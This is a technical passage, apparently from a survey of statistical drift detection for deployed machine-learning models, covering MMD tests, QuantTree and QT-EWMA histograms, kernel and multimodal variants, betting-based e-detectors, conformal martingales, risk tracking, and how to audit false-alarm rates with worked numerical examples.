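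The two features each equal −1 or 1, and they always agree before the drift and always disagree after it. Two records from the same side of the drift are identical half the time, and otherwise their squared distance is 8. Records from opposite sides always have a squared distance of 4. With h² = 2, the average similarity is (1 + e^(−2))/2 = 0.568 for records from the same side and e^(−1) = 0.368 for records from opposite sides. MMD² is therefore 2 × 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, well above zero even though neither feature's own distribution has changed.

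A permutation test for MMD needs to compute the similarities between records only once, because a shuffle changes which window a record belongs to but not the records themselves. Two windows of 500 records produce a million similarities to store. Each shuffle adds them up again in different groups, so 8,399 shuffles take about 8.4 billion additions. That is manageable for a daily check but not after every observation. Hinder and colleagues note that the computation MMD needs at each possible split grows with the size of the window, whereas methods that sort data into bins need a constant amount per split.

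Shuffling controls false alarms for any fixed width h, but the test's power depends heavily on h. If h is very small, almost every pair of different records has a similarity near zero, so the test has little to compare. If h is very large, the test responds mainly to changes in the average. A change in one feature can also be hard to detect because the distances between records include all the other features. This could be why MMD never raised an alarm when Singh shifted only the age feature.

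## Monitoring a multivariate stream with thresholds that fit any distribution

Permutation tests can compare many features at once, but reshuffling the data after every observation takes too much computation for a fast stream. Rank tests avoid the reshuffling but work on only one variable at a time.

Monitoring a stream also requires a stricter threshold than testing one batch. For an ARL0 of 5,000 records, a detector that tests separate batches of 32 records must use a significance level of 0.64%.

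*QuantTree* (Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues, 2018) solves the first problem with a special kind of histogram. The detector QT-EWMA (Frittoli and colleagues) extends it to streams.

### Bins that hold a chosen share of the data

A QuantTree histogram divides the space of possible records into K bins. The algorithm picks a feature at random, sorts the training records by it, and cuts off a chosen number of records from the bottom or the top, picking the end at random. These records define the first bin. The algorithm then repeats this on the remaining records, and the records left at the end belong to the last bin.

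Suppose a designer has nine training records of a machine's temperature and vibration and wants three bins with three records each. The first cut groups the three records with the lowest temperatures, and the second groups the three with the highest vibrations among the other six.

| Bin | Rule | Training records (temperature, vibration) | Chance that a new record falls in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature at most 14 | (12, 5), (13, 9), (14, 2) | 3/10 |
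| 2 | Temperature above 14 and vibration at least 6 | (16, 7), (18, 8), (21, 6) | 3/10 |
| 3 | Everything else | (17, 1), (20, 3), (23, 4) | 4/10 |

The last column comes from counting gaps. Nine sorted temperatures leave ten gaps, including the ones below the lowest and above the highest. Without drift, a new temperature is equally likely to fall in any of them. Three of the ten are below 14, so bin 1 has a chance of 3/10. If the new record is not in bin 1, its vibration is equally likely to fall in any of the seven gaps around the remaining six vibrations. Three of those gaps are above 6, so bin 2 has a chance of 7/10 × 3/7 = 3/10.

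These chances are averages over all possible training sets. For one particular training set, the true probability of bin 1 depends on where the third-lowest temperature fell. But this probability has the same distribution across training sets for any continuous data. A temperature's percentile is the share of all possible readings below it, and percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the temperatures. The probability of bin 1 is the percentile of the third-lowest temperature, so it is the third-smallest of nine uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(3, 7) distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

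The records outside bin 1 are still independent draws from the rest of the distribution, so the same argument applies to the next cut. Boracchi and colleagues use this to prove that any statistic based only on the bin counts has a null distribution that depends on just the number of training records, the batch size and the chosen shares, so the number of features doesn't matter either. Frittoli and colleagues later showed that the bin probabilities together follow a Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1. In the example, its parameters are 3, 3 and 4.

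A designer can therefore simulate a threshold once, drawing single random numbers in place of real records, and apply it to any continuous data. Boracchi and colleagues did this with 2.5 million simulated training sets. For 4,096 training records, 32 equal bins and batches of 64, their threshold for Pearson's chi-square statistic is 46 at the 5% level and 64 at the 0.1% level. The chi-square distribution would give 45.0 and 61.1, so its error is larger at the stricter level.

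The proof requires the training records and the drift-free stream to be independent draws from the same distribution, so autocorrelated data need preprocessing first. The features must also be continuous, because a cut through tied values can't separate the chosen number of records. Boracchi and colleagues therefore added slight random noise to two datasets with many repeated values. The direction of each cut must be chosen independently of the training data, which matters for one of the extensions below.

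### QT-EWMA step by step

QT-EWMA starts with a QuantTree histogram and an expected share π̃ⱼ for each bin, which is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the example. It also keeps a weighted average Zⱼ for each bin, with π̃ⱼ as its starting value. For every new record, it does the following:

1. Find the record's bin, and set yⱼ to 1 for that bin and 0 for the others.
2. Update each average: Zⱼ ← (1 − λ)Zⱼ + λyⱼ.
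3. Compute T = Σ (Zⱼ − π̃ⱼ)²/π̃ⱼ.
4. Raise an alarm if T is above the threshold hₜ for that time step.

With λ = 0.1, a first record in bin 3 changes the averages to 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, which gives T = 0.015. A second record in bin 3 raises T to 0.054, and ten in a row raise it to 0.64. T resembles Pearson's statistic, but it accumulates evidence from the whole stream instead of restarting with each batch.

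The thresholds keep the probability of a false alarm at α = 1/ARL0 at every step, given no earlier alarm. To find them, Frittoli and colleagues generated 1,000,000 training sets of 4,096 normally distributed numbers, built a histogram on each, and then generated a stream of 5,000 more numbers for each histogram. The first threshold, h₁, is the value that the test statistic exceeds at the first step in a fraction α of the streams. They then dropped those streams, found h₂ from the rest, and continued in the same way. Drawing the bin probabilities directly from the Dirichlet distribution, as in the later paper, cuts the computing time by 25%.

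For an ARL0 of 500, only about 45 of the million streams remain after 5,000 steps, which is too few to estimate a threshold. Frittoli and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve in powers of 1/t to the thresholds and also use it to calculate thresholds for later steps.

The target ARL0 is an average over training sets, so a team with an unlucky training set may get false alarms more often. This effect shrinks as the number of training records grows. With λ = 0.03, for example, Zⱼ is about as precise as a plain average of 66 records. If the histogram has 32 bins, errors in its expected shares add only about 2% to the average of T with 4,096 training records, but double it with 64. The simulated thresholds allow for this extra variation on average, but they cannot correct the errors in a particular team's histogram.

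### Target and achieved run lengths

Frittoli and colleagues compared QT-EWMA with four other detectors at target ARL0s of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000, using 5,000 drift-free streams for each target. Batch QuantTree tests separate batches of 32 records. SPLL also works in batches and measures how likely the records are under a Gaussian mixture. SPLL-CPM computes the same likelihood for each record and monitors it with a rank-based change point model. Scan-B compares a sliding window with several blocks of training data using MMD, the kernel distance from the previous section.

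| Detector | Source of the threshold | Achieved ARL0 |
|---|---|---|
| QT-EWMA | Simulation on artificial data | Close to the target |
| Batch QuantTree | Simulation on artificial data | Above the target |
| SPLL | Resampled training data | Below the target, especially at high targets |
| SPLL-CPM | Simulation for the change point model | Close to the target |
| Scan-B | Asymptotic formula | Off target, especially at high targets |

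Batch QuantTree is too cautious because its false-alarm rate is also an average over training sets. Suppose half of all histograms have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per batch and half have 1.5%. The first group runs for an average of 200 batches before a false alarm and the second for 67, so the overall mean is 133 batches, longer than the 100 expected from a constant rate of 1%. Frittoli and colleagues prove that the ARL0 of such a detector is at least the batch size divided by the average rate.

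SPLL-CPM controls false alarms even if its density model is wrong, because the likelihood reduces each record to one number, and ranks of single numbers have a known null distribution. However, a poor model reduces the detector's power. On recordings of insects' wing beats at different temperatures, QT-EWMA detected changes much sooner than either SPLL detector.

No detector was fastest on every dataset. With 4,096 training records, SPLL had the shortest delays on Gaussian data with 16 or 64 features, where its density model was correct. Scan-B also beat QT-EWMA on that data. QT-EWMA was fastest on average over seven real datasets with artificial shifts, including card payments and particle measurements. Scan-B was slightly faster on the insect recordings. QT-EWMA beat batch QuantTree in every setting.

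These experiments are good evidence that the simulation works, but they don't test its main assumption, that the observations are independent. Frittoli and colleagues ensured independence by drawing the streams at random from the datasets. Real sensor data in their original order could produce many more false alarms.

### Why Scan-B misses its target

Scan-B uses one fixed threshold h, set from a formula for the ARL0. The formula becomes exact only as h and the window length B both go to infinity with h/√B approaching a constant. A higher target ARL0 requires a higher h, so B must also grow to keep the formula accurate. In practice, B stays fixed because longer windows take more memory and computation, so the formula becomes less accurate as h increases.

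With the standard window of B = 100 and five reference blocks, Scan-B needs at least 500 training records. For a stream with 33 features, it stores 19,800 values, while QT-EWMA with 32 bins updates 32 running averages. Frittoli and colleagues had to shorten the window to 50 for 256 training records and to 20 for 128, and they didn't run Scan-B with 64. The fixed threshold also doesn't keep the false-alarm probability constant over time, so even with a correct ARL0, the chance of a false alarm in the first few hundred observations would not be the intended one.

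### Thresholds from resampled reference data

Thresholds for a powerful statistic such as MMD can be set by resampling instead of an asymptotic formula. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022) do this in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*. Their method repeatedly splits the reference data at random, using one part as the reference and the other as a drift-free stream. As in QT-EWMA, the thresholds change over time to keep the probability of a false alarm constant, given no earlier alarm. Seldon's Alibi Detect library includes detectors of this kind.

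QT-EWMA differs from a resampling detector mainly in that it needs reference data only to build its histogram, since its thresholds come from artificial data. A resampling detector also needs the reference data to represent the rare values that cause false alarms, and repeated splits can't add values that the data lack. Its designer also has to repeat the simulation for every new dataset.

Given 4,096 training records, for example, SPLL uses 1,024 to fit the density and the other 3,072 to find the threshold. Those 3,072 make only 96 separate batches of 32, but an ARL0 of 5,000 requires a threshold that fewer than one batch in 150 exceeds. Resampling can create many more batches, but only from the same 3,072 records.

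Resampled thresholds can miss the intended false-alarm rate even at an ordinary significance level. *Kernel QuantTree* (Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) tested Density Tree, a histogram whose threshold comes from resampled training data, at an intended rate of 5%. Density Tree's actual rate was between 7.5% and 7.8% on all 14 test problems. This result covers only one detector and one way of splitting the data, so it doesn't show that the method of Cobb and colleagues has the same error.

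### Starting with very little data

A team that has just retrained a model after a drift may have only a few dozen records of the new state. Frittoli and colleagues designed QT-EWMA-update for this case. It keeps the bins fixed but adjusts their expected shares after every record that doesn't trigger an alarm:

p̂ⱼ ← (1 − ω)p̂ⱼ + ωyⱼ, with ω = 1/(β(N + t)).

Here N is the number of training records and t is the number of records since monitoring began. With β = 1, p̂ⱼ is the plain average over all the records so far. This estimate improves quickly, but after a drift it also adapts quickly to the new distribution, which hides the change. Frittoli and colleagues chose β = 5 to slow the updates. If monitoring starts with 64 training records, the original estimate still has a weight of about 76% after 192 new ones, compared with 25% for β = 1.

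The updates use only the bins, so the null distribution still doesn't depend on the data, and the thresholds can be computed with the same kind of simulation. Updating shortened delays substantially with 64 or 128 training records, but made little difference with 256. Stopping the updates once the total reached 512 or 1,024 records helped further, because later drift could no longer affect the expected shares.

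### Drifts that leave the bin counts unchanged

A histogram detector misses any drift that only moves records within their bins. In the machine example, bin 1 contains every record with a temperature of at most 14. If vibration doubles in all of these cold records, each one stays in bin 1 and T doesn't change. The outer bins also have no outer edge, so a faulty sensor that reports −40 whenever the true temperature is below 14 doesn't change any bin count.

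More bins reduce this problem but make each bin's share harder to estimate. Frittoli and colleagues tried between 2 and 512 bins on Gaussian data, with 512 to 4,096 training records, and got the best results with 16 or 32 bins. Increasing the training set from 512 to 1,024 records helped considerably, but going beyond that helped little.

With 32 features, a 32-bin histogram has on average about one cut per feature, so it can miss many changes in how the features relate. Frittoli and colleagues don't recommend histograms for raw images or signals, and suggest extracting a smaller set of features first. That extraction can also hide a drift.

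### Kernel QuantTree

Kernel QuantTree replaces the straight cuts with balls. It picks a training record as a centre and puts the required number of the closest records in the first bin. It then repeats this with the remaining records. Everything outside the balls belongs to a residual bin, so cold readings that jump to −40 would usually move from a ball to the residual bin and change the counts.

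Stucchi and colleagues tried three distances. The Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the features' variances and correlations. The weighted Mahalanobis distance also allows for several clusters by fitting a mixture of four Gaussians. Rotating the data doesn't change the results with any of the three, but it can help or harm QuantTree, whose cuts follow the axes.

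Power here is the probability that a drifted batch has a higher test statistic than a drift-free one. The weighted distance had the best average rank of ten methods over the 14 problems. On card payments, it scored 1.00, while QuantTree scored 0.70, or 0.87 when the data were first rotated to their principal components. The Euclidean version scored only 0.60 on card payments and did poorly on most of the other real datasets.

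But the two more powerful distances can produce more false alarms than intended. The table gives false-alarm rates on artificial Gaussian data, where the intended rate is 5%.

| Features | Euclidean, 4,096 training records | Mahalanobis, 4,096 | Mahalanobis, 16,384 | Weighted, 4,096 | Weighted, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 4.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
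| 128 | 4.9% | 16.5% | 5.3% | 77.7% | 5.5% |

Stucchi and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the data, so a rate of 77.7% needs an explanation. They attribute it to badly conditioned covariance estimates, which make the distances numerically unstable. However, the average condition number, which measures this instability, was 344 in the case with 77.7% false alarms and 307 in the case with 5.5%. A difference this small is unlikely to explain the gap in false alarms.

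A more likely cause is that the proof treats the distance function as fixed in advance, while Kernel QuantTree estimates it from the same training records that it then sorts into bins. A covariance matrix fits the records used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. With 128 Gaussian features and 4,096 training records, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean is on average about 3% larger for a new record than for a training record. This difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, so too many new records fall outside the balls even without drift. The weighted distance makes the problem worse because it estimates four covariance matrices from the same data. The Euclidean distance uses no covariance matrix, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

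Using separate training records to estimate the distance and to build the bins would largely restore the conditions of the proof, but would leave fewer records for each step. Kernel QuantTree also works only on batches so far, and a version for continuous streams remains future work.

### Data with several normal modes

Some machines have more than one normal state. A robot arm may switch between two movements, so that each batch of sensor readings comes from one of them. Suppose 90% of readings fall in bin 1 during the first movement and 10% during the second. If both movements are equally common in the training data, the expected share is 50%. A normal batch of 100 readings from the first movement has about 90 in bin 1, which is eight standard deviations above the expected 50, so an ordinary histogram detector would raise a false alarm.

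In *Multimodal Batch-Wise Change Detection*, Stucchi, Magri and colleagues propose MultiModal QuantTree for this situation. It builds one set of bins for all the training data, calculates the share of each training batch that falls in each bin, and groups batches with similar shares into modes. The detector assigns each new batch to the mode it resembles most and tests it only against that mode's shares. It estimates the number of modes from the training data, using false-alarm control as the criterion.

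Separate thresholds for each mode also keep false alarms from concentrating in one mode. A single resampled threshold may give the right false-alarm rate on average, but far too many false alarms in one mode and almost none in another. With separate thresholds, however, any batch from a known mode counts as normal, so if the arm gets stuck on the first movement and never performs the second, the detector raises no more alarms than before.

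### Successors that don't use bins

*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) also builds on the EWMA chart, but replaces the bins with a kernel representation of the data, in which a change in distribution can show up as a change in the mean. This avoids dividing the space, though the chart still needs a suitable control limit.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams Leveraging Unsupervised Model Errors*, monitor a model's errors instead. They train a model on drift-free data to predict or reconstruct each observation, and record its squared error eₜ, with any value above C reduced to C. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of these errors without drift, their detector CUR-CUSUM computes

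φₜ = (eₜ − μ)² − σ² and Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + φₜ − c).

Without drift, φₜ averages zero, so subtracting c pulls the sum down. A change in the errors' mean or a rise in their variance pushes the sum up. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches h = 2C⁴ ln(ARL0)/c. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos prove that this threshold gives at least the chosen ARL0 if the errors are independent and identically distributed. They argue that a good model roughly satisfies this condition even when the data are correlated, because the model predicts most of the dependence. The detector misses drifts that make the errors smaller or less variable.

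The guarantee is also very conservative, because it allows for the worst-case spread of φ, as Hoeffding's inequality does. If σ = 1, C = 4 and c = 0.5, an ARL0 of 10,000 requires a threshold of about 9,400. When a drift raises the mean error by one standard deviation, W grows by 0.5 per observation on average, so detection takes about 19,000 observations, nearly twice the target ARL0. A threshold simulated from drift-free errors could be much lower, but the proof would no longer apply to it.

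## Tests that can be checked after every observation

QT-EWMA's simulated thresholds give a chosen ARL0, but any detector with a finite ARL0 eventually raises a false alarm. Testing by betting can limit the chance of ever raising one, however long the stream runs. A hypothetical bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each observation that drift has occurred. The designer chooses payoffs that leave the capital unchanged on average when there is no drift, so a large capital is evidence of drift.

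Statisticians call this capital a test martingale. If there is no drift, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching c. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise the expected capital above 1. If the bettor reaches c with probability q, the expected capital is at least qc, so q can't exceed 1/c. A detector that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks the capital after every observation.

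### Betting on a classifier's errors

Take a classifier with a known error rate of 0.1. The bettor multiplies the capital by 2.8 after an error and by 0.8 after a correct prediction. Without drift, the expected factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

The factors equal 0.28/0.10 and 0.72/0.90, so the capital measures how much better an error rate of 28% explains the results than one of 10%. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same kind of ratio.

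If the error rate is 0.3 from the start, the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.3 ln 2.8 + 0.7 ln 0.8 = 0.153 per prediction on average. The capital must reach 1,000 to raise an alarm. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so this takes about 45 predictions.

A late drift takes much longer to detect. While the error rate is 0.1, the expected capital stays at 1, but only because rare sequences with unusually many errors produce very large capital. The logarithm of the capital falls by 0.098 per prediction on average, so after 1,000 stable predictions the capital is typically around 3 × 10⁻⁴³. If the error rate then rises to 0.3, the bettor needs about 641 predictions to recover the losses and 45 more to reach a capital of 1,000, a delay of nearly 700 predictions.

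### Restarts and e-detectors

The remedy is to let a new bettor join at every observation with a fresh capital of 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a general theory of such restarts. If L is the latest factor (2.8 or 0.8 in the example), the detector can track either the total capital of all the bettors or the largest single capital:

- total (the Shiryaev–Roberts rule): M ← L(M + 1)
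- largest (the CUSUM rule): M ← L × max(M, 1).

Both start at M = 0, and neither needs to store the separate capitals. They are e-detectors, which means that when there is no drift, their expected value whenever the detector stops is at most the expected number of observations so far. It follows that raising an alarm at c gives an ARL0 of at least c. The bettors bring in one unit per observation, and fair bets can't increase the expected total. Since the total is at least c at the alarm, the expected number of observations must also be at least c.

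Restarts can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the new bettors' starting capitals add up to at most 1. For example, the bettor who joins at observation k could start with 1/(k(k + 1)). The table compares the three approaches for a threshold of 1,000 and a rise in the error rate from 0.1 to 0.3. The delays are estimates based on the average growth of the capital.

| Starting capital | Guarantee without drift | Delay if drift starts at once | Delay after 1,000 stable predictions | Delay after 1,000,000 |
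|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start only | At most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 45 | 686 | 641,000 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) at observation k | At most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 50 | 136 | 226 |
| 1 at every observation (CUSUM rule) | ARL0 of at least 1,000 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Late drifts take longer to detect under the stricter guarantee because bettors who join late start with very little money. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the drift. Under an ARL0 guarantee, the delay doesn't grow with that time.

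But an ARL0 guarantee alone doesn't rule out frequent early false alarms, since a few very long runs can raise the average. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that for restarted bets of this kind with a threshold of γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. For γ = 10,000, that is at most 1% over the first 100 observations.

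The guaranteed ARL0 can be far below the true one. By a standard approximation, the true ARL0 in the example is about 1,400 for the total and 16,000 for the largest capital. Calibrating the CUSUM rule to an ARL0 of 1,000 would lower its threshold to about 65 and cut its delay from 45 predictions to 27. When calibration isn't possible, Shin and colleagues recommend the total, since at the same threshold it never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM rule.

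They illustrate such a case with the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. The spread of the margins varies from season to season, and there is no long stable period to simulate from. The detector assumes only that the average margin is at most −1 before the change and that no margin exceeds 80 points either way. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

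This design requires defining normal performance, here as an average of at most −1. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to changes between any two unknown distributions in the same class.

### When the bets aren't fair

The bound from Ville's inequality can fail if the assumed baseline error rate is too low. If the classifier's true error rate is 12% instead of the assumed 10%, the expected factor is 1.04, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1,000 without drift is about 0.6% instead of at most 0.1%. At a true rate of 20%, the capital tends to grow, so a false alarm is eventually certain. If the true rate is below 10%, the bound still holds because the expected factor is less than 1.

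Clustered errors can cause even more false alarms. Suppose the long-run error rate is 10%, but successive errors have a correlation of 0.5. After one error, the chance of another is 55%, which makes the expected factor 1.9. The chance of a false alarm is then roughly 8%. The bets must be fair given everything that has happened so far, though the observations don't have to be independent. A designer who knew how errors cluster could restore fairness by offering smaller payoffs after an error.

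### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow for uncertainty about the baseline. Their monitor tracks a model's risk, which is its expected loss. The loss can be any measure of error with known limits, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The monitor computes an upper confidence bound U on the normal risk from labelled data, and updates a lower confidence bound L on the risk since deployment as new labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

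L > U + tolerance.

The tolerance lets a team ignore drift that does little harm.

L has to be valid at all times, whereas an ordinary confidence bound is valid only at one chosen time. One way to construct L is to run a separate bettor against each possible value of the risk and rule out any value whose bettor's wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever ruling out the true value is at most δ, so the lowest remaining value can serve as L. If L and U each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

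A Bonferroni correction can also cover an endless series of tests, for instance by giving test i a level of 6δ/(π²i²). But for δ = 10%, the threshold for the thousandth test is then about 5.3 standard errors. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, betting gave a tighter bound than this correction at every sample size.

They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested whether various distortions raised its error rate by more than 10 percentage points. In 50 runs per distortion, only moving the digits within the image did so consistently, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. In a second experiment, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they monitored for a 5-point fall in how often the set included the right one. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused such a fall.

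The guarantee also holds for drifting data if the observations are independent and L bounds their average risk since deployment. But that average reacts slowly to late drift, as DDM's growing window does. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30% after 10,000 predictions, the average takes another 3,333 predictions to pass 15%, the lowest possible alarm level for a tolerance of 5 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation, which replaces the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with an ARL0 guarantee.

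*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) applies another change detector to the same problem. The detector's expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

### Monitoring with few or no labels

Labels can take months to arrive, for example when a model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first model's error from the inputs alone. Because these estimates are often poor, the monitor flags inputs whose estimated error is above a threshold and tracks the share flagged, rather than the average estimate. The designer sets the threshold on labelled data to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping fewer than 20% of the flags wrong.

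Amoukou and colleagues compared this method with averaging the estimated errors. The first experiment used artificial shifts in four datasets. In the second, models trained on US census data from one state in 2014 made predictions for other states and years.

| Data | Method | Harmful drifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Share of flagged inputs | 83% | 11% |
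| | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Share of flagged inputs | 48% | 1.9% |
| | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

The comparison of the two methods on artificial shifts is hard to interpret because each method had its own definition of a harmful shift, which was one that the method detected when it used the true errors. On one dataset, 48 of 62 shifts were harmful by one definition and 10 by the other.

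The guarantee on false alarms also requires that the share of inputs flagged wrongly doesn't rise after deployment, which nobody can check without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but a shift towards inputs that merely look difficult could cause a false alarm. The monitor can't detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same.

A few true labels remove the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most of the data and correct its bias with the true labels. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 6% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 200 inputs with true labels, they imply 5%, but the actual rate is 12%. The method adds this 7-point difference to the 6% and estimates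 13%.

This estimate is right on average no matter how bad the labelling model is, as long as the labelled inputs come from the same distribution as the rest. Good artificial labels make the estimate more precise, which allows earlier alarms. Because poor labels can make it less precise, the method uses past data to adjust how much weight the artificial labels get.

### Conformal test martingales

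Conformal test martingales score how strange each observation is, for example by the size of the model's error, and bet on how the newest score ranks among all the scores so far. They don't need a known baseline or a bounded loss.

Suppose the first five errors are 2, 5, 3, 9 and 8. The newest error, 8, is the second largest. If the observations are exchangeable, it was equally likely to take any of the five places. The method turns its place into a p-value by drawing a random number between 1/5 and 2/5. The general formula is

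p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores)/n,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the equal scores include the newest one. Without drift, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It is also independent of earlier p-values, because the order of the earlier scores reveals nothing about where the next one will rank.

The bettor can then multiply the capital by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when p is uniform. A p-value of 0.3 gives a factor of 1.2. If the model starts making larger errors, small p-values become common and the capital grows.

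*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev et al., 2017) credits Ho (2005) with first using this idea to detect changes. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej et al., 2021) uses it to decide when to retrain a model. In an experiment on wine quality, the capital began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

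A conformal test can react to any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two gradual drifts in the share of one class. By their formula, the first raised the error rate from about 9% to 18%, which they considered harmless, and the second raised it from 19% to 29%. The conformal test behaved similarly in both cases and detected only sharp drifts consistently. It couldn't detect a drift that had happened before monitoring began, because the monitored data were exchangeable from the start. If a drift happens during monitoring, the new observations join the comparison group, so later ones gradually look less unusual and the evidence can fade.

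### Adapting to harmless shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a conformal monitor designed not to raise alarms for mild changes in the inputs. If older patients become twice as common, for example, the monitor gives older patients in the earlier data twice as much weight when it ranks a new score. A separate test of the inputs determines when to start this adjustment. An alarm from the main test but not the input test suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

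Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs in medical spending data without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary conformal test raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one didn't. They then changed the relation between inputs and labels and compared the weighted test with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking. The table gives average delays over 200 runs. The single tests had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarted ones had an ARL0 of 20,000.

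| Data | Conformal, single test | Risk tracking, single test | Conformal, restarted | Risk tracking, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Risk tracking was three to five times slower as a single test, but restarts removed most of the difference. The conformal test has another advantage here because it ranks the size of each error, while risk tracking recorded only whether the true value fell outside the prediction interval. Restarted risk tracking also takes much more computation because its total running time grows with the square of the number of observations.

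The weighted test's guarantee assumes that the weights are exact, but in practice the monitor estimates them from the data. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. They also corrected their main theorem, which originally lacked a condition needed for the p-values to be independent. Under this condition, each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, where the condition holds when there is no drift.

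### How fast a distribution-free test can be

Conformal tests lose capital during stable periods too. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the detection delay is at least about 9% of the length of the stable period. To avoid this, they restart the bets with starting capitals that add up to 1.

They simulated normal data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. Each row of the table covers 50 streams, which they monitored after the drift for five times the length of the stable period.

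| Stable observations | Drifts detected without restarts | Drifts detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | over 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The complete failure without restarts is partly due to an aggressive bet, which multiplies the capital by 0.15p^(−0.85). In a stable period, this typically shrinks the capital by about 65% per observation. A gentler bet would lose less. (The bet pays off on small p-values, but the paper's printed formula gives large ones when the mean rises, so anyone who copies it should reverse the ranking.)

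Even with restarts, the test missed most drifts that came after only 250 stable observations, probably because the new data soon made up much of the comparison group. Only those first 250 observations distinguish such a stream from one that had the new distribution all along. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no distribution-free test with a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm can reliably detect every possible drift after a fixed stable period.

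For late drifts, they prove that a more elaborate version, which learns how to score the data, approaches the shortest possible delay. With an ARL0 guarantee, that delay is log(ARL0)/I, the same as for a detector that knows both distributions. With a cap on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, it is log(T)/I, where T is the length of the stable period. For the simulated drift, I is 0.72, so the shortest possible delay after 1,000 stable observations is about 10 observations, while the delay in the experiment was 37. The simulations used the simpler version with a fixed score, so they don't show how close the learning version gets to the shortest delay in practice. The learning version also needs t(t + 1)/2 updates at observation t, or about half a million at the thousandth, far more than QT-EWMA.

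## Checking and choosing a detector

Every guarantee about false alarms depends on assumptions that a real stream may violate, and errors in formulas or software can also shift a threshold. A team should therefore measure a detector's false alarms on its own data before relying on it.

### Measuring false alarms

The audit starts with records from a period without known drift, kept in their original order because shuffling would hide the false alarms that dependence causes. The team cuts the records into separate stretches, each long enough to include the data's ordinary cycles. If there are too few stretches, the team can build more by joining long blocks drawn at random. The audit should use different data from those used to set the threshold. Oda, for example, calibrated detectors on drift-free streams from one set of random seeds and evaluated them on streams from another.

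Next, the team runs the whole system on each stretch, including the classifier, preprocessing, baseline estimation and any reset after an alarm. Testing the statistic alone isn't enough, because the same detector can have very different run lengths with different classifiers.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the reference data used to calibrate it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) checked a betting detector on 2,000 drift-free streams for each size of calibration set, drawing a new set for every stream, so its results are averages over calibration sets. A team that has already fixed its calibration set should also test the detector with that set, because an unlucky one can cause far more false alarms than average.

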